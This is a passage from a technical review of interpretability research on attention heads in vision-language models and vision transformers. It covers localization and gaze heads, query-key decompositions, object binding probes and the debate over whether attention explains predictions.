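Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that matching phrases to boxes requires little attention between objects. They trained a version of VisualBERT that combines image and text only at the end, so regions have few layers in which to attend to one another. After training on the matching task, it chose the right box 70.33% of the time, compared with 70.40% for the full model. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence is true of two photographs, the same change reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 61.4%. Interaction throughout the model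 helps on that task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from attention among regions or attention between regions and words.

### Nouns and spatial relations in descriptions of rooms

In *Attention as Grounding*, Ilinykh and Dobnik trained the captioning architecture from their 2021 study on 4,820 images of rooms with longer descriptions, including sentences such as "There's a coffee table in front of the couch." They measured how much of the attention from a noun phrase's words went to the object it described:

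$$P=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{s\in S}\alpha_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{36}\alpha_{tj}}$$

*T* is the set of words in the phrase, *S* is the set of boxes linked to it, and both sums also run over all the descriptions.

The descriptions came without links between phrases and boxes, so Ilinykh and Dobnik created the links automatically. They used a sentence-embedding model to compare each phrase with the detector's labels, then linked the phrase to the box with the most similar label. If several boxes tied, they linked the phrase to all of them. This method, the most accurate of the four they tried, was right 44.39% of the time on ten descriptions that the first author had linked by hand.

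That percentage is 87 of the 196 phrases extracted from the ten descriptions. Since 38 phrases had no suitable box, accuracy on the remaining 158 could be as high as 55%. Even so, a large share of the phrases in the main experiment probably had the wrong box.

The average proportion of attention on the linked objects was 16% in the first layer and reached 29% in deeper layers. The best head, the second in layer 6, reached 33%. Wrong links may have made these scores too low, because a head that always attended to the correct box would get no credit when the link pointed elsewhere. Ties raise the scores, because if a phrase is linked to six boxes labelled "chair", a head that spreads its attention evenly already scores 17%. But the links are the same in every layer, so ties alone can't explain the rise with depth.

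Ilinykh and Dobnik also extracted 1,260 spatial relations, such as "a cup on the table", where the cup is the target and the table is the landmark. In some heads in deeper layers, roughly 30% of the attention from the relation word went to the target's box. Attention to the landmark's box was weaker, at most about 18%, and spread over more layers. Ilinykh and Dobnik found these patterns harder to interpret than those for nouns.

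If "on" takes in information from both boxes, the model could relate the cup to the table at that word's position, without any link between the boxes.

### Localization, gaze and retrieval heads

Current VLMs have around a thousand heads or more, and researchers have developed several ways to find the few that locate what a text refers to. They often use RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that each describe one object, and a box that marks where that object is.

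Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads whose attention from the end of the phrase to the image is both strong and compact. They first kept the heads whose total attention weight on the image was high enough, at least 0.24 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They then marked the patches with above-average weight, grouped adjacent ones into clumps, and calculated spatial entropy, which is the entropy of the clumps' shares of the marked patches. One clump gives 0, and three equal clumps give 1.10. In each of 1,000 examples they selected the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy, and they ranked heads by how often they were selected. They call the top heads localization heads.

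This rule never uses the correct box. A head that put all its attention on a single attention sink would also have an entropy of 0, so Kang and colleagues compared the heads' maps with the true outlines of the objects. The maps of higher-ranked heads generally overlapped more with the outlines, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Combining the maps of just three heads, about 0.2% of those in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, located the right object in 87.2% of RefCOCO examples, compared with 87.8% for a model of the same size trained specifically to produce boxes. The location can therefore be read from these heads, but the study didn't test whether the model depends on them.

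Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used comic strips with six panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and measured how much attention went from the end of the question to the panel in question:

$$\text{GazeScore}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

*A*ₖ,ₖ is the total weight on panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always attends to the same panel scores poorly, even if its attention is strong and compact. Gandikota and Bau selected the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads (8.7%).

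They then redirected these heads' attention within the image to a chosen panel. The model described that panel 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. The same change to other heads didn't steer the answers, and applying it to every head made the output incoherent. Redirecting localization heads worked better than chance but less well than redirecting gaze heads. In ordinary photographs, steering the gaze heads towards an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

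The 8.7% figure depends partly on the test, since steering worked best with 100 heads. Some models had no comparable set. Peak accuracy was only 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, but they haven't tested this directly.

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured attention while a model wrote the coordinates of a box. A head's score is the total weight that an output position gives to the patches in the correct box, averaged over the output positions and then over 200 examples. They called the 20 highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads, which make up 1.7% to 2.6% of the heads in the four models they studied most closely.

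Setting the output of these 20 heads to zero cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on RefCOCO from 86.2% to 7.5%. The model still wrote valid coordinates, but usually for the wrong place. Removing 20 random heads instead left accuracy at 86.1%. Removing the original 20 also hurt other tasks, such as a counting test, where accuracy fell from 83.9% to 61.5%. Removing only the first five left RefCOCO accuracy at 79.3%, while removing the first ten cut it to 9.7%, which suggests that the heads can partly substitute for one another.

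The effect of removing heads depends on the position from which researchers measure attention when choosing them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell to 20.4% when Park and colleagues removed the 20 heads they had chosen by attention from the output. It was 51.1% when they removed heads chosen by attention from the prompt.

Attending to the right place also doesn't guarantee the right answer. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) tested models on sets of ten images, with one relevant to a question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a single head gave the most attention to the relevant image 83.2% of the time, but the model answered the yes-or-no question correctly only 67.6% of the time. Guessing would find the image 10% of the time and answer correctly 50% of the time, so the head beat chance by much more than the answers did.

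All three kinds of head link words to places in the image. Their scores don't measure attention from one object to another, so they don't show that related objects attend to each other. But setting a head's output to zero also removes any information the head passes between patches, so Park and colleagues' test can't rule out that attention between objects contributes. Blocking only the attention among image positions would isolate its effect.

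Heads that connect objects may also be hard to find with these scores. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified separate sets of heads for reading a region, binding information together, relaying it and choosing the language of the answer. Of the 32 reading heads, 23 were among Gandikota and Bau's top 100. Only 3 of the 18 binding heads were, about as many as expected by chance.

### A sharper score from a language model

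A test on GPT-2 small, a text-only model, comes closer to measuring attention between related things. In this model, head 5 in layer 1 links words of the same category. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green". In this head, a word doesn't attend to itself or to other copies of itself. If no other word in the text belongs to its category, it attends to the marker at the beginning.

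The score for this behaviour uses a shuffled list of words from several categories and a table *M* of expected links. *M* is 1 for two different words of the same category and 0 for everything else, including a word paired with itself. With *A* for the attention weights and *Q* for the set of words whose attention is scored, the result is

$$L=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\log\sum_k M_{qk}A_{qk}$$

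A lower score is better, and no other head in the model scores as low as this one. Replacing the word-position information with its average barely changed the score, so closeness in the text doesn't explain the links.

The logarithm favors heads that attend consistently to the expected words. Suppose one head puts 50% of the attention from both "cat" and "red" on the expected words, while another puts 99% from "cat" and 1% from "red". Both average 50%, so a same-cluster share would be equal for both, but the first scores 0.69 and the second 2.31, where lower is better. Unlike the same-cluster share, this score also gives no credit for self-attention.

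For a photograph, *M* could come from annotated relations, with separate versions for taxonomic, thematic and part-whole pairs. The score would then need a baseline for each object. If attention is spread evenly over 35 other objects, a tail with one related object scores 3.56, and an object with five scores 1.95. Subtracting a head's score from the baseline would make the two objects comparable.

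Researchers can't shuffle the objects in a photograph like a list of words. They could paste cut-out objects at random positions on a plain background to break the connection between relatedness and distance, but a model might process such pictures differently from real scenes. In ordinary photographs, they would still have to compare related and unrelated objects at similar distances. They would also need a lower limit on the weights, because a single weight of 10⁻²³, typical of many links in the captioning model's first layer, would add 53 to the sum before averaging and could outweigh all the other objects.

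## Why a head links two positions: similarity, context or shared object

An attention weight is high when a query matches a key, but the weight doesn't show which features matched. A head might link a cow to a fence because both are brown, because it sends attention from any object to the background, or because it has learned that cows and fences often appear together. Only the last would be an association between two kinds of object. Recent work breaks the match down into the features that produce it, mostly in vision transformers that process images without text.

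### Splitting a score into pairs of directions

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, start from the score before the softmax. If *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the vectors at two positions, the query is *W_q xᵢ* and the key is *W_k xⱼ*, so their dot product is

$$a_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W_q^{\top}W_k\,x_j$$

The score depends on the two matrices only through their product, so the queries and keys are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of that matrix's transpose would change the queries and keys without changing any score.

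Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, writes the product as a sum of simple parts, and the score then becomes a sum too:

$$W_q^{\top}W_k=\sum_n\sigma_n u_n v_n^{\top}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a_{ij}=\sum_n\sigma_n\,(x_i\cdot u_n)(v_n\cdot x_j)$$

Each *uₙ* and *vₙ* is a vector of length 1, and σₙ is the strength of the pair. Pan and colleagues call the three a mode. A mode raises the score if the attending position has a component along *uₙ* and the target has one along *vₙ*. Pan and colleagues use "grouping" for modes that link similar positions, because the two vectors point the same way, and "contextualisation" for modes that link unlike positions, because the vectors differ.

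Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers. The first number is 1 for brown patches and 0 for others. The second is 1 on an animal and −1 on the background. One mode has *u* = *v* = (1, 0) and links brown to brown. The other has *u* = (0, 1) and *v* = (0, −1), and links animals to background. (It also links background to animals, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.) Head A gives the colour mode a strength of 3 and the background mode a strength of 1, and head B does the opposite. These are the scores from a patch on a brown cow's back, with the vector (1, 1):

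| Target | Vector | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's leg | (1, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Brown fence | (1, −1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Green grass | (0, −1) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Head A gives the cow's leg a higher score than the grass, and head B does the reverse. Both give the fence a score of 4, but most of that score comes from colour in head A and from the fence being background in head B. Neither head contains information about cows or fences as such.

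The decomposition leaves out the query bias, a constant vector that many models add to every query. Pan and colleagues ignore it because it doesn't depend on the input. But its dot product with a key does depend on the key, so the bias can raise one target's score equally for every attending position. Attention sinks behave this way, so some of them may not appear in the modes.

### From the same object to its surroundings

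Pan and colleagues tested 16 vision transformers from six families, including CLIP and several models that learned from images without labels. They used the Odd-One-Out dataset, whose 2,001 images each show a group of similar objects and one that stands out. In each image they took one patch from the odd object and one from the group, then measured how much of each patch's attention went to the odd object, the group and the background.

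In most models, a patch in the early layers attends mainly to its own kind of object, and the share of attention going to the background or to the other kind grows with depth. SimMIM, which was trained to predict the pixels of hidden patches, instead attends more to the same kind of object in later layers. It no longer does so after fine-tuning on image classification. The architecture stayed the same, so the training objective is probably the cause.

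"The same object" loosely describes what this test measures. The test apparently counts attention from a patch in the group to any member of the group. In a picture of a dozen oranges and one lemon, a link between two oranges therefore counts as grouping, even though they are separate objects with a taxonomic relation.

The background result also lacks a base rate. If the background fills most of a picture, the rise in later layers could partly mean that attention becomes less selective. Attention sinks could also contribute to the rise.

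A second test avoids these problems because it uses only the models' weights. For each head, Pan and colleagues computed how closely the two directions of each mode agree, and gave stronger modes more influence on the average:

$$\cos_{\text{avg}}=\sum_n\frac{\sigma_n}{\sum_m\sigma_m}\,(u_n\cdot v_n)$$

In the example, head A scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and head B scores −0.5. In the real models, the average score is high in early layers and tends to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. Patch vectors in these models tend to share a common direction, so even two random patches have a positive cosine similarity. When Pan and colleagues used the similarity of random patches as the baseline, the score still fell with depth, but the preference for similar patches looked weaker.

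Several models become more like-to-like again in their last few layers: SimMIM before fine-tuning, the DINO and DeiT models, and the largest of the original vision transformers. One line in the article's introduction states the opposite, probably by mistake. Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers reflect the training objective most directly. Reconstructing a hidden patch requires patches to be consistent with one another, while classification draws on different aspects of a scene.

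SimMIM fits this explanation well, but other models fit it less well. The late rise appears in DeiT and the largest vision transformers, which learned to classify images, and is missing from the encoder of I-JEPA, which learned without labels. Pan and colleagues point out that I-JEPA has a separate network, the predictor, for its training task, and that the average is high throughout that network. This could explain the I-JEPA result, but the explanation came after the result was known. Training more copies of one architecture on different objectives would be a better test.

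These findings don't contradict the patch experiment in *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See*. That experiment found that the distance attention covered barely changed across layers, but it didn't measure which object attention reached. It also divided each image into just 36 squares, so many objects would fit inside one or two of them, leaving little to group.

### What the directions respond to

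A pair of directions is more informative if one can find out what each of them represents. For modes in a DINO model, Pan and colleagues looked through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the eight images that produced the highest scores. They then marked the patches that responded most to each direction. Some of the results are easy to interpret:

| Layer | Attending patches | Target patches |
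|---|---|---|
| 6 | An animal's face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
| 7 | The lower part of a car | The upper part and wheels |
| 8 | A fish, or another thing in someone's hand | The person |
| 10 | A kettle | Its background |

The first two link parts of an object. The third links a fish and the person holding it, which is the closest of the three to a thematic relation. Pan and colleagues suggest that this link could add the attribute of being held to the fish's vector. But the mode also responds to other things in people's hands, so its first direction may represent held objects in general, or even small objects in front of a body, rather than fish specifically.

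The examples also come from each mode's top images, so a mode whose top eight show people holding fish may show a much less clear pattern in an ordinary photograph. As a broader check, Pan and colleagues used ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with objects outlined by people. They took the top five images for each mode and checked whether its two directions responded most strongly to the same object. Such matches were more common in early layers than in late ones, although the models differed considerably.

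If attention carries context, a background patch's vector should change when the object beside it changes. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, looked for this effect in four DINOv2 models, which are newer relatives of DINO. They ran 900 photographs through each model, both whole and cropped, and measured how much a patch's vector changed when its pixels stayed the same but its surroundings differed. In each model's most sensitive middle layer, the vectors of background patches 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32% to 67% more than those of background patches at least 64 pixels away.

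Most of that difference came from location, because objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same place in different photographs, the difference disappeared in two of the models and shrank to 8% and 20% in the other two. Those two have register tokens, which are extra positions with no image content that act as sinks in place of image patches. Some of the remaining effect may come from patches that contain a few pixels of the object itself, and cropping removes the wider scene as well as objects. The experiment therefore supports contextualisation, but the effect is much smaller than in the uncontrolled comparison.

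### Linking objects in order to compare them

A task can also require a model to link two unrelated objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two coloured shapes were the same in both shape and colour. A harder task used two pairs of shapes, and the model had to judge whether both pairs had the same relation. For example, a pair of identical shapes matched another identical pair even if the two pairs used different shapes. The CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

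For each head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much attention went from an object's patches to the rest of the image. In CLIP's early layers, most heads keep attention within an object, which they call the perceptual stage. Attention within objects peaks in layer 3, and attention between the two shapes of a pair peaks in layer 6 for the simpler task and layer 5 for the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the pairs peaks after that. This is the relational stage. In later layers, nearly all attention from the shapes goes to background patches, which Lepori and colleagues think may serve as storage. These curves follow the most extreme head in each layer, so they show which layers have a head that makes each kind of link, but not how many heads do.

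They also changed the vectors to find out what each stage does. In early layers, they could replace the colour of one shape with that of another without affecting its form, and the model's answer changed accordingly. From layer 5 onwards this no longer worked, presumably because the model had already made its comparison. For the harder task, they found separate directions in layer 5 for "same" and "different". Adding the "different" direction to an identical pair made the model treat it as mismatched, whatever its shapes and colours.

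The two stages don't appear in every model. DINO showed no clear transition on the harder task, and neither did a model trained from scratch on the simpler one. Lepori and colleagues then gave untrained models extra training goals. One rewarded separate representations of shape and colour, and another rewarded attention that moved through the stages in order. Guessing would score 50% on these tests:

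| Extra goal | Accuracy, two shapes | Accuracy, two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | Not tested | 94.1% |

On the harder task, directing attention to the right places did not help unless the vectors there also held usable information about the shapes.

The order of the stages resembles the shift from grouping to contextualisation, and the captioning model's shift from early parts to later scenes. But the links in the relational stage don't depend on the objects being related. The model has to link a red square to a blue circle before it can determine that they are different. Likewise, if a VLM is asked whether two animals in a photograph are alike, a strong link between them may reflect the comparison rather than a relation the model has already detected.

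### Patches of one object

Keeping track of which patches belong to the same cow is an instance of what cognitive scientists call object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it with a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors of two patches, *x* and *y*, and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

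$$p(x,y)=\text{sigmoid}\left(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\right)$$

Here *b* is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The expression has the same form as an attention score, so a head could in principle use whatever information the probe finds. The probe outperformed a simpler one that added separate scores for the two patches. It also outperformed one that first assigned each patch to a category, which suggests that the vectors distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object.

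In the ADE20K scenes, always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in each model's best layer:

| Model | Accuracy | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| ViT-L, trained on labelled images | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 |
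| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 |

Like SimMIM, MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Its probe result is slightly below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got from a single cut-off on the distance between patches, so there is little evidence of binding in MAE. This complicates the idea that reconstruction encourages grouping. SimMIM's attention may stay on similar patches without the model distinguishing between objects that look the same.

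The distinction between individual objects also fades in DINOv2's later layers. In a picture of three red cars and a red boat, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance in early layers and by individual object in middle layers. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the cars together. Shared category is therefore a more plausible explanation for a link between two cars in a late layer than in a middle one.

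Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, adds that a single accuracy figure hides the effect of distance. In DINO and CLIP models, the probability that a probe recognises two patches as parts of the same object falls steadily as they get farther apart, then levels off above zero. Binding is weaker in large objects, and it groups parts with their wholes. For example, a cow's tail may count as bound to the nearest part of its body, while its head and hindquarters do not count as bound to each other.

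Li and colleagues tested whether attention uses this information by comparing the probe's score in one layer with the attention weights in the next, using a picture with two identical cars. The correlations in middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201. Squaring them shows that the two measures share only about 3% to 4% of their variation. Li and colleagues conclude that binding guides attention, but nearby patches are more likely to belong to the same object, and a correlation can't separate the influence of binding from that of proximity.

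An ablation by Li and colleagues gives somewhat stronger evidence that the information matters. In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they isolated the part of each vector that the probe used and shuffled it among the patches. A retrained classifier then divided the scenes into individual objects less accurately, and its overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving every patch the average binding vector of its true object raised the score to 37.0%. They don't claim to have shown that binding causes better performance. The shuffle could also have removed other useful information, and it affected everything later layers did with the vectors, not just attention.

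In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) come closer to testing attention itself. They identified heads that follow continuous lines and contours, one of the cues people use to group parts into objects. Removing these heads often made the vectors less informative about which patches belong together.

Patches of one object can be bound by attending to the same region, even if they don't attend to each other. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes heads in which all the patches of one bus attend to one region of the image and the patches of a second bus attend to another. Grouping patches by the part of the query that produces this pattern scored 0.615 on a measure of agreement with the true objects, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.289 for grouping them by the model's final vectors. If the shared region is on a traffic light, every patch of the bus will have a strong link to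 the light, although the light serves only to distinguish that bus from the other.

### Separating position from content

Pan and colleagues' modes can respond to location as well as to appearance. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separate the two by first splitting each patch's vector into three parts:

$$x_i=m+p_i+c_i$$

The first part, *m*, is the average vector over all images and positions. The second, *pᵢ*, is how the average at position *i* differs from *m*. The remainder, *cᵢ*, is particular to the image, and they call it content. If *M* stands for the product *W_q*ᵀ*W_k*, the score splits as well:

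$$x_i^{\top}Mx_j=c_i^{\top}Mc_j+c_i^{\top}Mp_j+p_i^{\top}Mc_j+p_i^{\top}Mp_j+\text{terms with }m$$

The first term matches content with content, the next two match content with position, and the fourth matches position with position. Doshi and colleagues measured how much each term contributes in every mode. They ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through a vision transformer trained on labelled images and through DINOv2, a model of similar size.

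In both models, the terms that involve content account for most of the interaction, especially in deeper layers. DINOv2 combines content with position more than the model trained on labels does, and it spreads the interaction over more modes. Individual modes tend to specialise, with some responding almost only to position and others almost only to content. The paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about how similar the two directions of a mode are in the model trained on labels. According to the caption, the two directions are similar in early layers and nearly unrelated in late ones in both models, which matches what Pan and colleagues found.

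This is evidence against the idea that heads in these models link patches mainly because of where they are. It is weaker evidence for links based on meaning, although Doshi and colleagues describe content as semantic. Content includes everything that varies between photographs, so a mode that links brown to brown is a content mode. Distance can also have an indirect effect, because neighbouring patches usually look alike. Patches at the top of a photograph often show sky, so the average vector there will contain some information about sky, which this method assigns to position.

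### Isolating category and binding

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a feature they want to find instead of interpreting whatever modes a head has. They collect keys that match a query on that feature and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They multiply each query *q* by each key *k* to get a matrix, average the matrices in each group, and subtract:

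$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\left[qk^{\top}\mid\text{match}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[qk^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose that a query for fruit is (1, 1), the key for "apple" is (1, 2) and the key for "horse" is (−1, 2). The difference is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second number in the keys is the same for both words, so it cancels. This leaves the first number, which distinguishes fruit from other things. A singular value decomposition of this matrix then gives the relevant directions for queries and keys.

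Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads they had trained on artificial data with known features. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature, as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent the features separately. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two text-only language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The first experiment used heads that pick out the members of a requested category from a list. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, needed only one direction. They swapped the components along these five directions between a word in the requested category and a word outside it. Much of the attention moved to the second word, far more than when they swapped five random directions. Some stayed on the first word,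 so the heads must also use features that the method didn't capture.

The second experiment tested a different kind of binding, remembering which item is in which box. The model read nine statements such as "the jam is in box Z" and then had to name the box for one item. Lee and colleagues separated two features that a head could use to find the box: the order in which the pairs appeared, which took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the item, which took up nine or ten. Swapping either feature between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

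This is more direct evidence of why a head links two positions than the modes provide, because changing the feature changed the attention. But the heads in the first experiment match items to a category named in the prompt, which is a taxonomic task. Nobody asked the models to find things that merely go together. The method also finds only features that a researcher thinks to look for.

There is less work on VLMs. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) decomposes the interactions between question words and image patches in LLaVA-1.5, and finds that a few modes account for most of them. Applying the same analysis to links between image patches would be more relevant to whether a VLM relates one object to another.

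### Distinguishing a feature from an association

These methods can show that a head links two patches because of their colour, positions or category. It is harder to show that a head has learned an association between two kinds of object, such as cows and fences. The head might link any animal to any background, as head B does in the first example. It would then link every cow to fences without having learned anything specific about cows and fences.

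General features probably account for many of the links. The vision transformer that Doshi and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 modes each, or 9,216 modes. The 1,600 object labels used by the captioning model's detector form about 1.28 million pairs. A model of this size has too few modes for each pair to have its own, so any associations it has must mostly combine broader features, such as being an animal or being something people hold. General features and associations therefore differ only in degree.

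One way to measure it is to cross two sources with two targets. With *a* for the average score between two kinds of object, the quantity of interest is

$$I=(a_{\text{cow, fence}}-a_{\text{cow, carpet}})-(a_{\text{cat, fence}}-a_{\text{cat, carpet}})$$

If a head links all animals equally to all backgrounds, *I* is 0. It is also 0 if fences attract the same extra attention from everything. A positive value means that attention from cows favors fences over carpets more than attention from cats does.

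Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose that in head B, a brown cow has a score of 4 with a brown fence and 3 with a grey carpet, while a black cat has 3 with both. *I* is then 1, entirely because the cow and fence are both brown. If the cat were brown too, *I* would be 0. The comparison, which none of these studies made, would therefore still need controls for appearance and distance. If a preference remained after those controls, contrastive covariances could help to find the directions responsible for it. Swapping those directions between a fence and a carpet would then test whether the cow's attention shifted accordingly.

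## From attention weight to effect on the answer

Suppose a head in a VLM links a dog to its leash with a weight of 0.8, and the model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the dog is on a leash. The link may still have contributed nothing to the answer. The leash's value vector could be so short that 0.8 of it barely changes the dog's vector. Later layers might not use the change, for instance if the answer position takes its information from the leash's patches and none from the dog's. Or another head could supply the same information, so the answer would be the same without the link.

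### The size of what a head adds

A measure that takes the length of the value into account comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. After a head adds up its weighted values, it multiplies the sum by an output matrix, *W_O*. Both steps are linear, so the output at position *i* is a sum of separate contributions:

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$$

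Here *W_V* and *b_V* are the matrix and bias that produce the values. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution of position *j* by the length of α*ᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*) instead of by α*ᵢⱼ* alone. In this invented case, a dog attends to three objects:

| Target | Weight | *f*(*x*) | Length of *f*(*x*) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leash | 0.60 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Fence | 0.30 | (0, 4) | 4 | 1.20 |
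| Tree | 0.10 | (0, −10) | 10 | 1.00 |

The leash has the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution, measured by length. The length of a single contribution can also be misleading, because contributions can cancel. The fence and the tree push the dog's vector in opposite directions, so together they add only (0, 0.2), which is less than the leash adds. Length also doesn't show whether later layers respond to a change in the direction of the contribution.

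Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a text-only transformer, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT places a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads give it very large weights. The separator's transformed vectors were short where the weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, so the heads took little information from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. In a German-to-English translation system, the measure matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

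The weights are therefore most misleading for positions that behave like attention sinks. If image regions resemble ordinary words in this respect, a strong link between two informative objects probably moves a fair amount of information. An easy check in the captioning model would be to replace each weight in the same-cluster share with the length of the corresponding contribution.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

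Researchers studying text models had already raised the wider question of whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two kinds of test on a variety of language tasks. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), the models were simple recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, with an attention mechanism on top.

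One test compared the attention weights with gradient-based scores, which estimate how much the prediction would change if a word's vector changed slightly. The two were often uncorrelated. In the other test, Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost the same. Suppose a model puts most of its attention on "brilliant" when it classifies a film review as positive. If that attention can move to "by" without changing the classification, it is hard to argue that attention to "brilliant" was the reason the review was classified as positive.

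Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats each attention weight as independent of the model. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the parameters that compute them, so there may be no single set of parameters that produces all the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. They also argued that finding alternative weights doesn't rule out the original ones as an explanation, because a prediction can have more than one explanation.

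To test whether the learned attention weights had any special value, researchers gave them to a simpler network that processed each word separately and had to combine the words using the weights it was given. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative weights did not work as reliably as the learned ones.

The reply weakens Jain and Wallace's second test, but it doesn't show that the original model depended on its attention weights. Weights that help another network must contain information about which words matter, but the original model could have got that information another way. In a recurrent network, the vector for "by" also contains information about the words before it, so attention to "by" may retrieve some of what "brilliant" contributed. The deeper layers of a transformer have the same problem, because their vectors also mix information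 from different positions.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "explanation" for three different claims. The first, about routing, is that a head moved information from the leash to the dog. The weight and the transformed value together are good evidence for this, since the head's output is calculated from them. The second, about plausibility, is that people find the link a convincing account of the answer. The third, about faithfulness, is that the link helped to produce the answer. Supporting this claim requires evidence that changing the link changes the answer.

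When attention links related objects, it is easy to mistake a plausible explanation of the model's answer for a faithful one. A reader may accept a link from a dog to a leash without testing it by intervention, because it looks like something a sensible model would use. The same reader may dismiss a link from the dog to a patch of sky as noise, even though that patch might hold information that the answer depends on.

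According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should study attention when other methods estimate an input's effect on the output directly. For links between objects, a reasonable answer is that a method that scores inputs can show that the dog and the leash both affected the output, but not whether information passed from one to the other.

### Measuring each head's contribution

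*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of attention weights and effects in large VLMs. Kim and colleagues studied ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from four families: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. For each model, they used 200 photographs with a single main object that the model named correctly.

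They began with ablation, which means removing or blocking a component to see how the output changes. They blocked the information that text positions received from the image through one head at a time, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct word. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. The changes were small. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases.

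Redundancy can produce this result even when heads matter. Suppose the model names the dog if either head A or head B is intact. Removing either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both stops the model from naming the dog. Testing one head at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither contributes.

Kim and colleagues therefore removed many heads at once. For each photograph, they ran the model 10,000 times, each time with a different random 75% of its heads ablated. They rescaled the correct word's logit so that it was 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact, then fitted a linear regression:

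$$\hat{\pi}(x)=\sum_n\theta_n x_n+b$$

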